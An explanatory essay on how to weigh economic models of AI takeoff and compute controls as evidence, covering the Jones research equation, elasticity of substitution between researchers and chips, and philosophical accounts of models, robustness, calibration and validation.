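# How to judge economic models of AI takeoff and compute controls as evidence

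## What do models of AI takeoff and compute controls try to predict?

AI takeoff is the transition from AI having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming influence. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) traces the usual mechanism to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could then build a better successor, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. AI has begun to contribute to its own development. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

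Economists and forecasters have built mathematical models to predict whether the loop speeds progress up or fades with each round. People also use these models to debate the restrictions that governments have begun to place on AI chips, because the value of a restriction depends on how fast AI would advance with and without it.

### Two ways to time a takeoff

The speed of a takeoff depends on which events mark its start and end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that what counts as a takeoff is usually ambiguous.

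Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test that needs only economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by familiar standards, because an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year. At a more familiar 3 percent, doubling takes about 23 years.

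In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects to measuring takeoff by economic growth, because growth is a lagging effect of AI capabilities. He argues that safety depends on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that this could come years before growth picks up. One very capable and very expensive system might be enough to gain political influence, while an economic boom requires cheap systems deployed everywhere. He compares this to European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth took off only around 1850. He grants that growth could also pick up before the point of no return, and his main objection to the measure is that the two are only loosely connected.

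Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures takeoff by AI's capability rather than by economic output. It estimates the time between when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritized them. There must also be enough chips to run all the copies of the AI. Davidson admits that the 20 percent starting point is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving could bring AI to 5 percent, and by 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy. World output is about $100 trillion a year and half of it pays for labor, so doing a fifth of that work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. No statistical office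 records what share of tasks AI *could* do, and Davidson concedes that it will be hard to measure.

Estimates of takeoff speed depend on the chosen start and end points, even within one framework. Davidson's median estimate for going from AI that can perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform 100 percent is about three years. But he guesses that going from AI that matches professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks to AI that far surpasses them would take less than one year. Figures of "three years" and "under a year" may therefore come from the same report, and neither means much unless both capability levels are given.

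### Effective compute

Most of these models measure the input to AI progress in computing power, or compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is when it learns from data. Developers can also get more from the same number of operations by finding better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. If a result that once took 100 units of compute now takes 25, efficiency has quadrupled. By one measure in the paper, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

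Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In Davidson's illustration, one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, increase effective training compute more than tenfold a year. Physical compute grows four- to fivefold a year and efficiency about threefold, so effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold.

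Effective compute multiplies physical compute by a factor for algorithmic progress, but that factor is hard to pin down. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes progress that reduces the compute needed for a given capability from progress that increases the capability reached with a given amount of compute. Only the first gives a factor that can directly multiply physical compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which most of the innovations tested brought small gains that were the same at every scale. Together these gains came to less than a tenfold improvement, roughly a tenth of the total at 2023 levels of compute. Where gains do depend on scale, developers must keep buying more compute to get them, and the measured rate of progress depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. There may therefore be no single conversion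 factor between old and new software, and effective compute is best read as a bookkeeping device.

### Export controls, caps and pauses

Compute governance is the regulation of AI through computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* why chips attract regulators. Chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which anyone can copy. Regulators can count chips, sellers can withhold them, large clusters use enough power to be noticed, and a handful of firms dominate key steps in chip production.

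With export controls, a government stops its firms from selling advanced chips to rival countries. The important forecast is how far the rivals fall behind, and for how long. A cap limits the compute in one training run or one cluster. Sastry and colleagues discuss a hardware version that limits how chips connect to one another. For caps, the important forecast is how soon better algorithms make a dangerous capability achievable with less compute than the cap allows. In an agreed pause, states or companies promise each other to stop large training runs for a time and accept checks. Negotiators need to know how quickly a cheater with hidden chips could get ahead.

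Algorithmic progress wears down all of these. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) works an example with the H100, a leading AI chip: at threefold progress a year, a model that needed 10,000 of them in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Other rates give very different lifetimes. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that run from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining at small scale to tenfold for the whole training process. At the high rate a fixed ceiling lets through ten times as much effective compute after one year, and at the low rate after nearly six. (The estimates cover different things, so part of the spread is a matter of definition.)

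These calculations all assume a constant rate of algorithmic progress. If AI takes over algorithmic research, that rate may rise, and estimating how long a compute cap will stay effective would then require a model of takeoff.

### The research equation

The model that most authors start from is one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

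- A is the stock of useful knowledge. In AI models it usually stands for algorithmic efficiency.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- L is the amount of research labor.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher, which sets the overall scale.
- λ (lambda) is the gain from added effort. It is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.5, doubling the workforce raises the speed of progress by only 41 percent.
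- β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. It is greater than zero, so each proportional advance takes more work than the last.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β), which falls as A rises unless L rises too. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the workforce has to quadruple each time A doubles to keep the growth rate constant. When growth is steady, the growth rate of A equals the growth rate of L times λ/β, the returns ratio. Here the ratio is 0.5, so a workforce that grows by 10 percent a year yields growth in A of about 5 percent a year. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because research inside the model produces the progress, but lasting growth needs a workforce that keeps expanding for reasons outside the model.

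AI could itself supply that expansion. Ord models this in the standard way, by setting L equal to compute times A, so that more efficient software means more automated researchers on the same chips. Whether progress then accelerates depends on whether the returns ratio exceeds 1. Chan and colleagues use r for this ratio, but Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2, although both pass 1 when λ equals β.

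Ord also warns that if A measures efficiency, the model describes only a growing number of equally able workers, and he suggests that "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since real systems could also become more intelligent.

### When one input runs short

Research labor is not the only thing an AI company needs. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and experiments take chips. The elasticity of substitution, written ε (epsilon), measures how easily one input can replace another: it is the percentage by which the mix of inputs shifts when their relative price changes by one percent. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use a related number, ρ = (ε − 1)/ε, in the formula that economists commonly use to combine two inputs. For inputs X and Z with equal weights, output is

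Y = (½X^ρ + ½Z^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If X is automated researchers, Z is compute for experiments, and ρ = −1 (so ε = 0.5), the formula reduces to 2XZ/(X + Z). With one unit of each, output is 1. Ten times as many researchers raise output to 1.82, and a hundred times as many raise it to 1.98. Output stays below 2 no matter how many researchers are added, because compute is fixed. If the two inputs were perfect substitutes (ρ = 1), the hundredfold increase would raise output to 50.5.

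This elasticity matters to both sides of the policy debate because it affects how well chip controls work. If it is low, withholding chips holds back even a rival with a vast automated workforce. The higher it is, the more easily the rival can make up for missing chips with research labor.

### Small equations and large simulations

A parameter-sensitivity model consists of one equation or a few, and its author varies the parameters to see how the result changes. Ord's analysis is of this kind, and so is *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which reduces the feedback to one "reproduction number", by analogy with epidemics. When this number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. A reader can check the algebra in an afternoon and see which number determines the result, but can't get a date from the algebra alone, or learn about any effect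 that the author left out.

A calibrated simulation links many equations, and a computer solves them together. Modelers set the parameters so that the simulation reproduces chosen targets, which may be measurements or only judgments. Davidson's simulation connects software research, hardware research, spending on training and world output, then repeats the calculation with randomly drawn parameters to get a range of takeoff times. It uses familiar semi-endogenous equations of the Jones type to turn research spending into progress, and substitution formulas like the one above to represent partial automation. The simulation gives its results in years, which is what planners want, but those results depend on inputs such as the increase in effective compute needed to go from automating 20 percent of tasks to automating 100 percent. Davidson's best guess for that increase is 10,000-fold, and his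 plausible range is 10-fold to 100 million-fold.

Some work falls between the families. Cunningham and colleagues start with Jones's equation, add one feedback loop at a time, and only then put in numbers. Two of them describe that calibration as "very loose" and a first draft in a note for METR, a group that measures AI capabilities.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) says that compute-based models and takeoff analyses increasingly shape expectations and investment, but that the field lacks independent validation of the influential ones. Language models largely drafted this RAND review under human direction.

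Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, use both kinds to argue that governments should prepare in advance for an intelligence explosion, because progress during one would outpace normal policymaking. To answer the worry that ideas get harder to find, they cite estimates of the returns ratio. That ratio does not account for tasks that AI cannot yet do, so they also use a larger model with separate software and hardware sectors, though they note that there are no data on which tasks will resist automation. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives reason to doubt that there will be a clear warning. In its model, self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be rapid without self-amplification.

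Disputes over how long a control must last draw on both kinds of model for a similar reason. Suppose a government asks how many years a cap on training runs would keep some capability out of reach. The erosion sum gives an answer only if algorithmic progress keeps its present pace. To drop that assumption, the analyst needs the research equation, where the pace depends on research labor and, once AI supplies the labor, on efficiency itself. To get an answer in calendar years, the analyst then needs starting values for compute, spending and automation, and rules for how each affects the others, which means building a simulation. Advocates of short and long controls can each cite a model, and they may be disagreeing about λ, the elasticity of substitution, or an equation that only one of the models contains.

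## What can a model show when it adds no new observations?

Whether it has one equation or hundreds, a model of takeoff contains no observations except those its author put in. In Ord's version of the research equation, with C for compute, the growth rate of A is

δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With compute fixed, the growth rate of A rises with A whenever the returns ratio is above 1. This is a theorem, so observations of AI companies are not needed to prove it and could not refute it.

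To apply the theorem to real companies, we need bridging premises, which link the model's quantities to things in the world and have to be argued for outside the model. A must match algorithmic efficiency as researchers measure it, and copies of an AI system must do the work that L stands for. λ and β must also keep their values when the workforce is far larger than any on record, and a shortage of chips for experiments must not stall the research. A critic can accept the algebra and still reject the forecast because one of these premises looks doubtful.

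Gibbard and Varian (1978) make the same distinction in *Economic Models*. They describe a model as a story with a specified structure, which is not yet about anything real. The textbook theory of the firm becomes an "applied model" once someone specifies that the firm is General Motors and the products are its cars. Only then can its statements be true, nearly true or badly wrong. Explaining something with an applied model takes two steps. The first is to show mathematically that the conclusions would be true if the assumptions were. The second is to claim that the assumptions are close enough to the truth to make the conclusions roughly true, and they write that "no argument within the model can be given" for this claim.

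How accurate the parameters must be varies from case to case. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, so the returns ratio is 2. If the true λ is 10 percent lower, the ratio is 1.8 and progress still accelerates. If β is 0.57 instead, the ratio starts at 1.05, and the same error lowers it to 0.95, which reverses the conclusion.

### Predictions and purposes

Economists often defend unrealistic assumptions with an argument from Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He wrote that a theory "is to be judged by its predictive power" for the phenomena it is meant to explain, regardless of whether its assumptions look realistic. Gibbard and Varian reconstruct his reasoning with falling objects. The assumption that a ball dropped from a roof falls through a vacuum is false but harmless, while the same assumption about a feather gives a badly wrong answer. No general standard of realism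 separates the two cases, so in this argument we should judge the assumption by how accurate its conclusions are.

Gibbard and Varian agree that there is no such standard, but they object that economists often use models to extrapolate to new situations, such as an economy after a change of policy. A model's past accuracy is a reason to trust its extrapolation only if that accuracy came from assumptions that were roughly right and will stay so. Takeoff is an extreme case because an equation might fit decades of human research and fail once machines do the research, and there has been no intelligence explosion to check its predictions against. Friedman's test still works for predictions of next year's algorithmic efficiency, but a model that predicts an explosion and one that doesn't may both pass it.

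Friedman also wrote, less provocatively, that the question is whether assumptions are "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand". In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2020) similarly argues that we should assess models by whether they are adequate for particular purposes. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* gives an example from climate science. Researchers gave some CMIP6-generation climate models less weight, or left them out, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. Calling those models good or bad would have made little sense without specifying the purpose.

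This is the most useful of the philosophical accounts for takeoff models, because the people who consult these models want different things. A research funder deciding which parameter to measure first may need only the growth formula above. A negotiator choosing between a two-year pause and a five-year one needs numbers that the formula can't supply. However, the account doesn't explain how to establish that a model is adequate. Parker (2024), in a handbook chapter also called *Model Evaluation*, lists limited observations of the system among the obstacles to doing so, and nobody has yet observed a takeoff.

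### Caricatures, credible worlds and analogies

Modelers sometimes distort reality on purpose. Gibbard and Varian call the resulting models caricatures, as opposed to approximations, which distort as little as their simplicity allows. One of their examples is Michael Spence's model of education. Employers may value a degree partly because the sort of person who finishes one also does the job well. To isolate that effect, Spence started by assuming that education has no influence on productivity, though he didn't think this was even close to true. A more realistic model might have hidden the effect.

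A model of research in which software does all the work and the stock of chips never changes is a caricature of the same kind. It isolates the feedback from better software to more research. Gibbard and Varian say that we can learn from a caricature only if we have some reason to think its conclusion would hold under different exaggerations.

In *Credible Worlds* (2000), Sugden doubts that the best-known economic models are simplified pictures of reality. One of the two he examines closely is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, in which each seller knows the quality of the car and buyers know only the average. Quality is spread evenly over a range, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner. At a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p will sell, so the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and three-quarters of p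 to a buyer, which is less than the price. This holds at every price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

Thomas Schelling's model uses only coins and a grid of 64 squares. Dimes and pennies represent two groups of people. A coin stays where it is if, say, at least a third of its neighbors are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition. Sharply segregated neighborhoods tend to form even though the rule also lets coins stay in mixed ones. Sugden ran the model on a computer and got the same result.

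Read literally, each result concerns a world that doesn't exist. If people lived on checkerboards, came in exactly two colors and followed this rule, their cities would be segregated, and that, Sugden points out, is a theorem and not an empirical claim. Akerlof and Schelling plainly want readers to believe something about real markets and real cities. Getting there takes an inductive leap, and Sugden distinguishes three ways of making it. Let F be the cause in the model and R the result:

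- Explanation: we see both F and R in the world, and infer that F causes R there too.
- Abduction: we see R, and infer that F is at work.
- Prediction: we see F, and infer that R will occur.

Readers of Schelling's segregation model can use it in any of these ways, because segregated cities exist and people's preferences can be studied. An intelligence explosion has not happened, so a model of one can only be used for prediction, and it is disputed whether the conditions that would produce one, such as a returns ratio above 1, are present.

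Sugden thinks the leap from a model to the real world is safer the more easily we can believe that the model's world could be real. He compares such a model to a realistic novel, whose characters are invented but must act in character. The model's assumptions should fit together naturally and fit what we know about causes. Akerlof's assumption that prices settle where supply meets demand has support from many real and laboratory markets. Takeoff models do less well by this measure. Readers are familiar with research that gets harder as it advances, but they have little experience to help them judge what is believable about a laboratory whose entire research staff is software. Sugden admits that he can offer only a few criteria for credibility, and that nobody has really justified inductive inference.

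In *Economic Models as Analogies*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2013) argue, more modestly, that much of what economists know consists of cases rather than general rules, and that a model is a "theoretical case" that people can compare with a real problem. They treat models, data and experiments equally as sources of cases. Someone wondering whether automated research will accelerate could therefore compare it with both Jones's equation and an industry in which machines took over part of the research, and ask which is more similar. In *Economic Models as Argumentative Devices*, Aydinonat objects that this emphasis on similarity overlooks the role of idealizations, and proposes treating models as arguments. His approach is better suited to disputed forecasts, such as those that build on I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, because critics can identify and reject a premise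 more easily than they can refute a loose resemblance.

### Chameleon models

All of these accounts leave room for abuse. In *Chameleons*, Pfleiderer (2020) uses the title term for models whose assumptions have dubious connections to the real world but whose conclusions people apply to it without enough criticism. A chameleon starts as a "bookshelf model", according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss 2014). Its terms seem to have something to do with reality, and its assumptions are not so odd that a reader would dismiss them at once. Others then cite the result without the assumptions and draw policy advice from it. When somebody challenges the assumptions, defenders reply that the model was only ever an illustration and that all models are unrealistic, then go back to giving the policy advice once the challenge has passed.

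Suppose an advocate of emergency controls says that models show AI research exploding once AI can do it. A skeptic asks for evidence that a shortage of chips for experiments won't hold the research back, and the advocate answers that the model only explores what would happen if it didn't. Opponents of controls can do the same with a model in which a low elasticity of substitution rules out an explosion. Exploring the consequences of an assumption is legitimate work, but someone who defends a model this way can't also use it to support a policy conclusion.

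Pfleiderer gives several reasons why chameleon models persist. One is the idea, usually traced to Friedman, that we shouldn't judge a model by its assumptions. Another is the argument that all models deserve equal standing until a definitive test has been done. For takeoff, such a test might come only after governments have made their decisions, so equal standing would mean that any model could justify any policy. mathbabe's *Chameleon models* (2014), a blog post on Pfleiderer's paper, adds that the assumptions matter more as the stakes grow.

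### Agreement among models

Several models that agree might seem to prove more than one model alone. The best-known version of this idea is in the biologist Richard Levins's *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), which argues against copying nature in full detail. Doing so might take a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Levins preferred to treat one problem with several simple models that make different simplifications. He called a result that appears in all of them a robust theorem, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

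Levins's example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wide range of conditions. He derived it from a model with a few distinct kinds of environment, and then separately from one in which environments vary continuously. Both models ignore genetics, so he added a third with a simple genetic mechanism, and its results also supported the claim.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, argue that much theoretical work in economics is of this kind. Economists rederive familiar results from altered assumptions because it is usually hard to tell which idealizations make a result unreliable. An earlier version, *Economics as robustness analysis* (2007), concludes that if a result survives a change in some assumption, the falsity of that assumption is no longer a reason to criticize the result. For example, the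 growth formula at the start of this section falsely assumes that compute is fixed. But if λ exceeds β and compute grows, the growth rate rises even faster, so objecting that the stock of chips is not fixed does not undermine the conclusion.

Sugden replies that such reasoning never leaves "the world of models". Someone who has tried checkerboards may feel sure that hexagons would give the same result, but still needs a reason to think the result holds in Philadelphia. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, answer that he takes models too literally, as stand-ins for real systems. They see modeling as inference from assumptions to conclusions, and robustness as a check on how reliable that inference is.

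Criticizing Levins's paper, Orzack and Sober (1993) had already argued that robustness confirms nothing, because deriving a result in a new way adds no new evidence about the world. If we knew that at least one of the models was true, their agreement on a result would show that the result is true, but usually we know that all of them are false. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, accept robustness analysis as a method of discovery but think that philosophers have greatly exaggerated how well it can confirm results. One of their reasons is that the models are rarely independent of each other. Kuorikoski and his coauthors replied in *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (2012).

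Odenbaugh's *Robustness Redux* presents a dilemma. When a modeler replaces a worrying idealization, the replacement is either true or another idealization. If it is true, the modeler could have used it from the start and would not have needed robustness. If it is another idealization, the worry remains. This argument is too strong for the chip example above, where changing a false assumption did show that the assumption was not producing the result. But it is right about assumptions that all the models share, because varying the other assumptions cannot test them.

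Levins's own paper gives an example. Biologists had concluded from two different models that species with a high natural growth rate have smaller average populations. But in both models they had unintentionally assumed that a high growth rate also makes a population crash faster when it is too large. When Levins considered predators that remove a constant share of the population, the result could reverse. Suppose the environment can support 1,000 animals and predators take them at a rate of 0.1. In the simplest version of the equation, the population then settles at 1,000 × (1 − 0.1/r), where r is the natural growth rate. The population is 500 when r is 0.2 and 800 when r is 0.5.

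Many takeoff models start from Jones's equation and treat λ and β as constants. If ten of these models made different assumptions about investment, hardware and the order in which AI takes over tasks, and all produced an explosion, that would be some reassurance that the result doesn't depend heavily on those assumptions. Their agreement would not be evidence that λ and β stay constant, because all ten models assume they do.

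### How far a result should move a belief

Bayes's rule makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. Suppose someone gives an intelligence explosion a 30 percent chance, and then learns that a team of modelers has obtained one in its model. What matters is how likely the team was to get that result in either case. Say the probability is 0.9 if an explosion is really coming and 0.8 if it isn't. (These numbers are only an illustration.) The new probability is

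(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.33

The belief rises from 30 percent to about 33 percent. It would have risen to 56 percent if modelers would have obtained an explosion only 30 percent of the time when none was coming.

A figure as high as 0.8 is plausible. Someone building a small model can get an explosion by choosing λ above β, and may have started the project because an explosion seemed interesting. By the same arithmetic, a bottleneck is weak evidence when it comes from a skeptic who was nearly certain to find one. Surprising results count for more. If the team in the example had tried and failed to get an explosion, the belief should have dropped from 30 percent to about 18 percent.

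Ten such results would take the belief to 58 percent if they were conditionally independent given whether an explosion is coming. But if all ten teams started from the same equation and the same guesses, the last nine results add almost nothing.

A theorem can change the beliefs of someone who already finds its premises likely. If a person thinks three independent bridging premises are each 70 percent likely, and a model shows that together they imply an explosion, that person should think an explosion is at least 34 percent likely (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The model adds no new observation, but it shows what follows from the person's existing beliefs. Evidence about any of the premises is now also evidence about the explosion.

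### Five kinds of claim

People use takeoff models to support claims of very different strength. It helps to sort these claims into five kinds. The order makes models easier to compare but is not an established scale. A modest claim of a later kind can be easier to support than an ambitious claim of an earlier kind.

| Kind of claim | Example | What it needs besides the mathematics |
|---|---|---|
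| Possibility | Research could accelerate without any new chips | Assumptions that fit together and conflict with nothing we know |
| Threshold | Research accelerates once the returns ratio passes 1 | Evidence that the equation has the right form |
| Direction | Taking chips away from a rival slows its research | Evidence that the effect has the same sign under every plausible equation |
| Size | Halving the rival's chips halves its research output, if the elasticity is 0.5 and researchers are plentiful | Evidence for the equation and its parameters under those conditions |
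| Forecast | An explosion will begin before 2030 | Evidence that the conditions will arise and that nothing left out of the model will prevent the result |

Schelling made only the first kind of claim for his checkerboard model, writing that it can persuade us that "certain mechanisms could work". That was enough to refute anyone who thought segregation must come from segregationist policies or strong prejudice. A possibility claim about takeoff can likewise refute the view that a fixed supply of chips makes acceleration impossible, but it doesn't establish how likely acceleration is. A threshold claim doesn't establish which side of the threshold we are on. Levins aimed for the third kind of claim. He deliberately gave up precision and stated his predictions as inequalities, because those were more likely to hold when the model changed.

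The formula for combining researchers and chips can give effects that have the same direction but very different sizes. For example, a rival might have 100 units of automated researchers and one unit of compute, then lose half the compute. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, its research output falls by half, from 1.98 to about 1.00. If researchers and chips are perfect substitutes, output falls by half a percent, from 50.5 to 50.25. Both results support the claim that export controls slow the rival down, but a government deciding whether the controls are worthwhile has to know which assumption about substitution is closer to the truth.

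## What do calibration, validation and sensitivity analysis each prove?

A modeler has to compare the model with data to find out which assumption about substitution is closer to the truth. Modelers use the word "testing" for several different procedures, and they don't agree on what to call each one. In *Testing ecological models*, Rykiel (1996) found that some authors considered validation essential, some considered it impossible, and some thought a model could only fail it.

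An invented example shows how the procedures differ. Suppose a score for AI capability has risen by about 12 points a year for five years, while training compute quadrupled every year. A modeler proposes that

yearly gain = a × (quadruplings of compute that year) + s

where a is the gain from each quadrupling and s is the gain from better algorithms. A government wants to know what would happen if it froze compute, which would leave only s.

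### Does the program solve the equations?

Code verification checks that a program calculates what its equations imply. The usual method is to run the program on a case with an exact solution. In Ord's version of the research equation, suppose compute is fixed, λ exceeds β by 0.5, and the units make the constant equal to 1. Then dA/dt = A^1.5. If A starts at 1, the exact solution is A = 1/(1 − t/2)², so A reaches 4 after one year. A program that updates A twice a year gets 2.42, and one that updates it ten times a year gets 3.38. The first program would make takeoff look much slower than the equation implies, only because its time steps are too long.

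*The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (Babuška and Oden, 2006) argues that people can verify code with high confidence, and that validating the mathematical model is the bottleneck. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) prefers the term "bench-marking" for comparing a numerical solution with an exact one, because agreement between the two shows nothing about whether either matches the physical world. It also points out that people build simulations to study cases that have no exact solution, where this check is unavailable.

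### Fitting a model

To calibrate the invented model, the modeler picks values of a and s that reproduce the observed 12 points a year. This shows that the equation can reproduce the target, which is worth knowing because some equations can't. But with two adjustable numbers and only one target, the model was almost certain to match. Some economic models have just enough parameters to match one year's statistics exactly, so their perfect fit is no evidence for them.

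*Calibration* (Dawkins, Srinivasan and Whalley, 2001) distinguishes calibration, which calculates parameter values deterministically from data, from econometric estimation. An econometric estimate comes with a measure of its uncertainty. If the five yearly gains were 10, 13, 12, 11 and 14 points, their average is 12 with a standard error of about 0.7, which is roughly how far the average might be off because of chance variation between years.

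A standard error is calculated on the assumption that the equation has the right form. Suppose the true relationship is y = x², and a modeler who can observe x only between 0 and 1 fits a straight line. With enough data, the best line is y = x − 1/6, and its slope has a tiny standard error. The line is never off by more than 0.17 within the observed range, but at x = 3 it gives 2.83 when the true value is 9. Sargsyan (2015) notes that more data do not help a model that has structural errors. In this example, more data would shrink the standard error without correcting the line.

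### Parameters that the data can't separate

In the capability example, a = 10 and s = 2 fit the record perfectly. So do a = 2 and s = 10. If the government froze compute for five years, the score would rise by 10 points in the first case and by 50 in the second. The data identify the sum of a and s, but they don't identify s, which is the number that the government needs. Another twenty years of the same kind of data would not help, because compute and algorithms always advanced together. (λ and β can be hard to separate for a similar reason.)

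Economists have known about this problem since at least 1950. Keane quotes Koopmans, Rubin and Leipnik, who wrote that year that passive observation can never distinguish between mathematically equivalent ways of describing the same data. To choose between them, the investigator needs assumptions about the form of each equation. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt report that many modern macroeconomic models fit the aggregate data equally well but give different answers to policy questions. They think that data on individual firms and households can decide between these models.

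Suppose the modeler finds one earlier year in which compute did not grow and the score rose by 3 points. That year sets s at 3 and a at 9. In *Measuring the Sensitivity of Parameter Estimates to Estimation Moments* (2017), Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro propose that researchers report how much each estimate would change if each fact used in the fitting were slightly wrong. Here, lowering that year's gain by one point lowers s by one point and raises a by one point. If a reader suspects that developers had unreported chips that year and that the score would have risen by only 1 point without them, the reader can work out that s should be 1 and a should be 11.

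In a model with two parameters, readers can see which fact determined which number without a formal measure. In a simulation with dozens of parameters, a computer searches for the values that fit best, and readers can't tell unless the author reports it. The formal measure is an approximation for small errors, and it doesn't test whether the equations are right.

### Testing on data that nobody used

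Validation usually means comparing a model's output with real-world data. In a hindcast, the modeler starts the model at some past date and compares its output with what happened next. A hindcast is an out-of-sample test only if nobody used the later data to build or fit the model, which is hard to guarantee because modelers know recent history. Someone who writes a takeoff model in 2026 and "predicts" 2023 to 2025 from earlier data has probably discarded any equation that fit those years badly. A forecast published before the event avoids this problem.

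According to Oreskes and colleagues, groundwater modelers who split their data in two tune the model on the first part and call the comparison with the second part "verification". The model usually fits the second part poorly, so the modelers adjust it again, and the second part becomes calibration data too. Oreskes and colleagues suggest saying that such a model has "forced empirical adequacy", which would sound much less reassuring to the public than "verified". They also cite a review of five cases in which researchers later checked the forecasts of groundwater models and found that none had been accurate.

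Their main argument is that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, meaning show that it is true. Proof is possible only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where nothing outside the stated premises can interfere. They give the example of someone who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the person is out because of a death in the family. The statement was incomplete, and no list of exceptions could have covered every possibility. Models of natural systems are open in the same way, because their inputs are only partly known and even the measurements depend on further assumptions.

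When such a model fails a test, something in it is wrong, but the modeler may not be able to tell what. Passing doesn't prove the model correct, because other models might have passed too, and two errors in the model might have canceled out. Oreskes and colleagues therefore speak of confirmation, which is a matter of degree and grows stronger with more observations or more varied ones. They recommend describing a model's fit with words such as "good", "fair" or "poor", because readers may then ask what the standard is.

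By this standard, as they say themselves, nobody has ever verified a scientific hypothesis of any kind, so being unverified is no special defect of takeoff models. It is more useful to compare how much confirmation each model has, and under what conditions. If compute quadruples again next year, both versions of the capability model predict a gain of 12 points. If the score does rise by 12, both pass an out-of-sample test, but the government still doesn't know what a freeze would do, because either a freeze or a takeoff would change the conditions under which the models passed.

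### The dispute over calibration

Economists have argued for decades over whether calibration is a respectable way to get numbers from a model. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made it popular with their 1982 model of booms and recessions. They defended it in *The Computational Experiment* (Kydland and Prescott 1994), where they compare a model economy to a thermometer. A thermometer's maker marks 0 where the mercury stands in ice water and 100 where it stands in boiling water, then uses it to measure unknown temperatures. Similarly, an economist sets a model's parameters so that its results roughly match known answers, then uses it on a new question. Kydland (2005) says in his Nobel lecture that there are usually many such known answers.

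Kydland and Prescott take many of their parameter values from simple averages. For example, the share of national income that goes to workers sets one number in the production formula, and the share of time people spend at work sets another parameter. They don't choose the values that best fit the economy's ups and downs. They also reject statistical tests of the whole model. They argue that every model is an abstraction and therefore false, so a test with enough data will almost certainly reject it.

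The new question that they asked was how much the American economy would have fluctuated after the Second World War if changes in technology had been the only disturbance. The answer depended on how the model represented work:

| Assumption about work | Fluctuations (variance of output) relative to the actual economy |
|---|---|
| Only hours per worker change | 55% |
| The same, but past leisure affects how much people value leisure now | Nearly 70% |
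| Only the number of workers changes | About 100% |
| Hours and the number of workers can both change, and people move in and out of work at no cost | About 90% |
| The same, but moving in and out of work is costly | 70% |

Kydland and Prescott settled on about 70 percent, using the last model. They argue that economists should choose a model because established theory supports it, not because of its answer or its fit. They also report that several other changes, such as adding workers of different ages, barely altered the estimate. Even so, models carefully calibrated to similar facts attributed anywhere from about half to all of the fluctuations to the same cause, because they made different structural assumptions about work.

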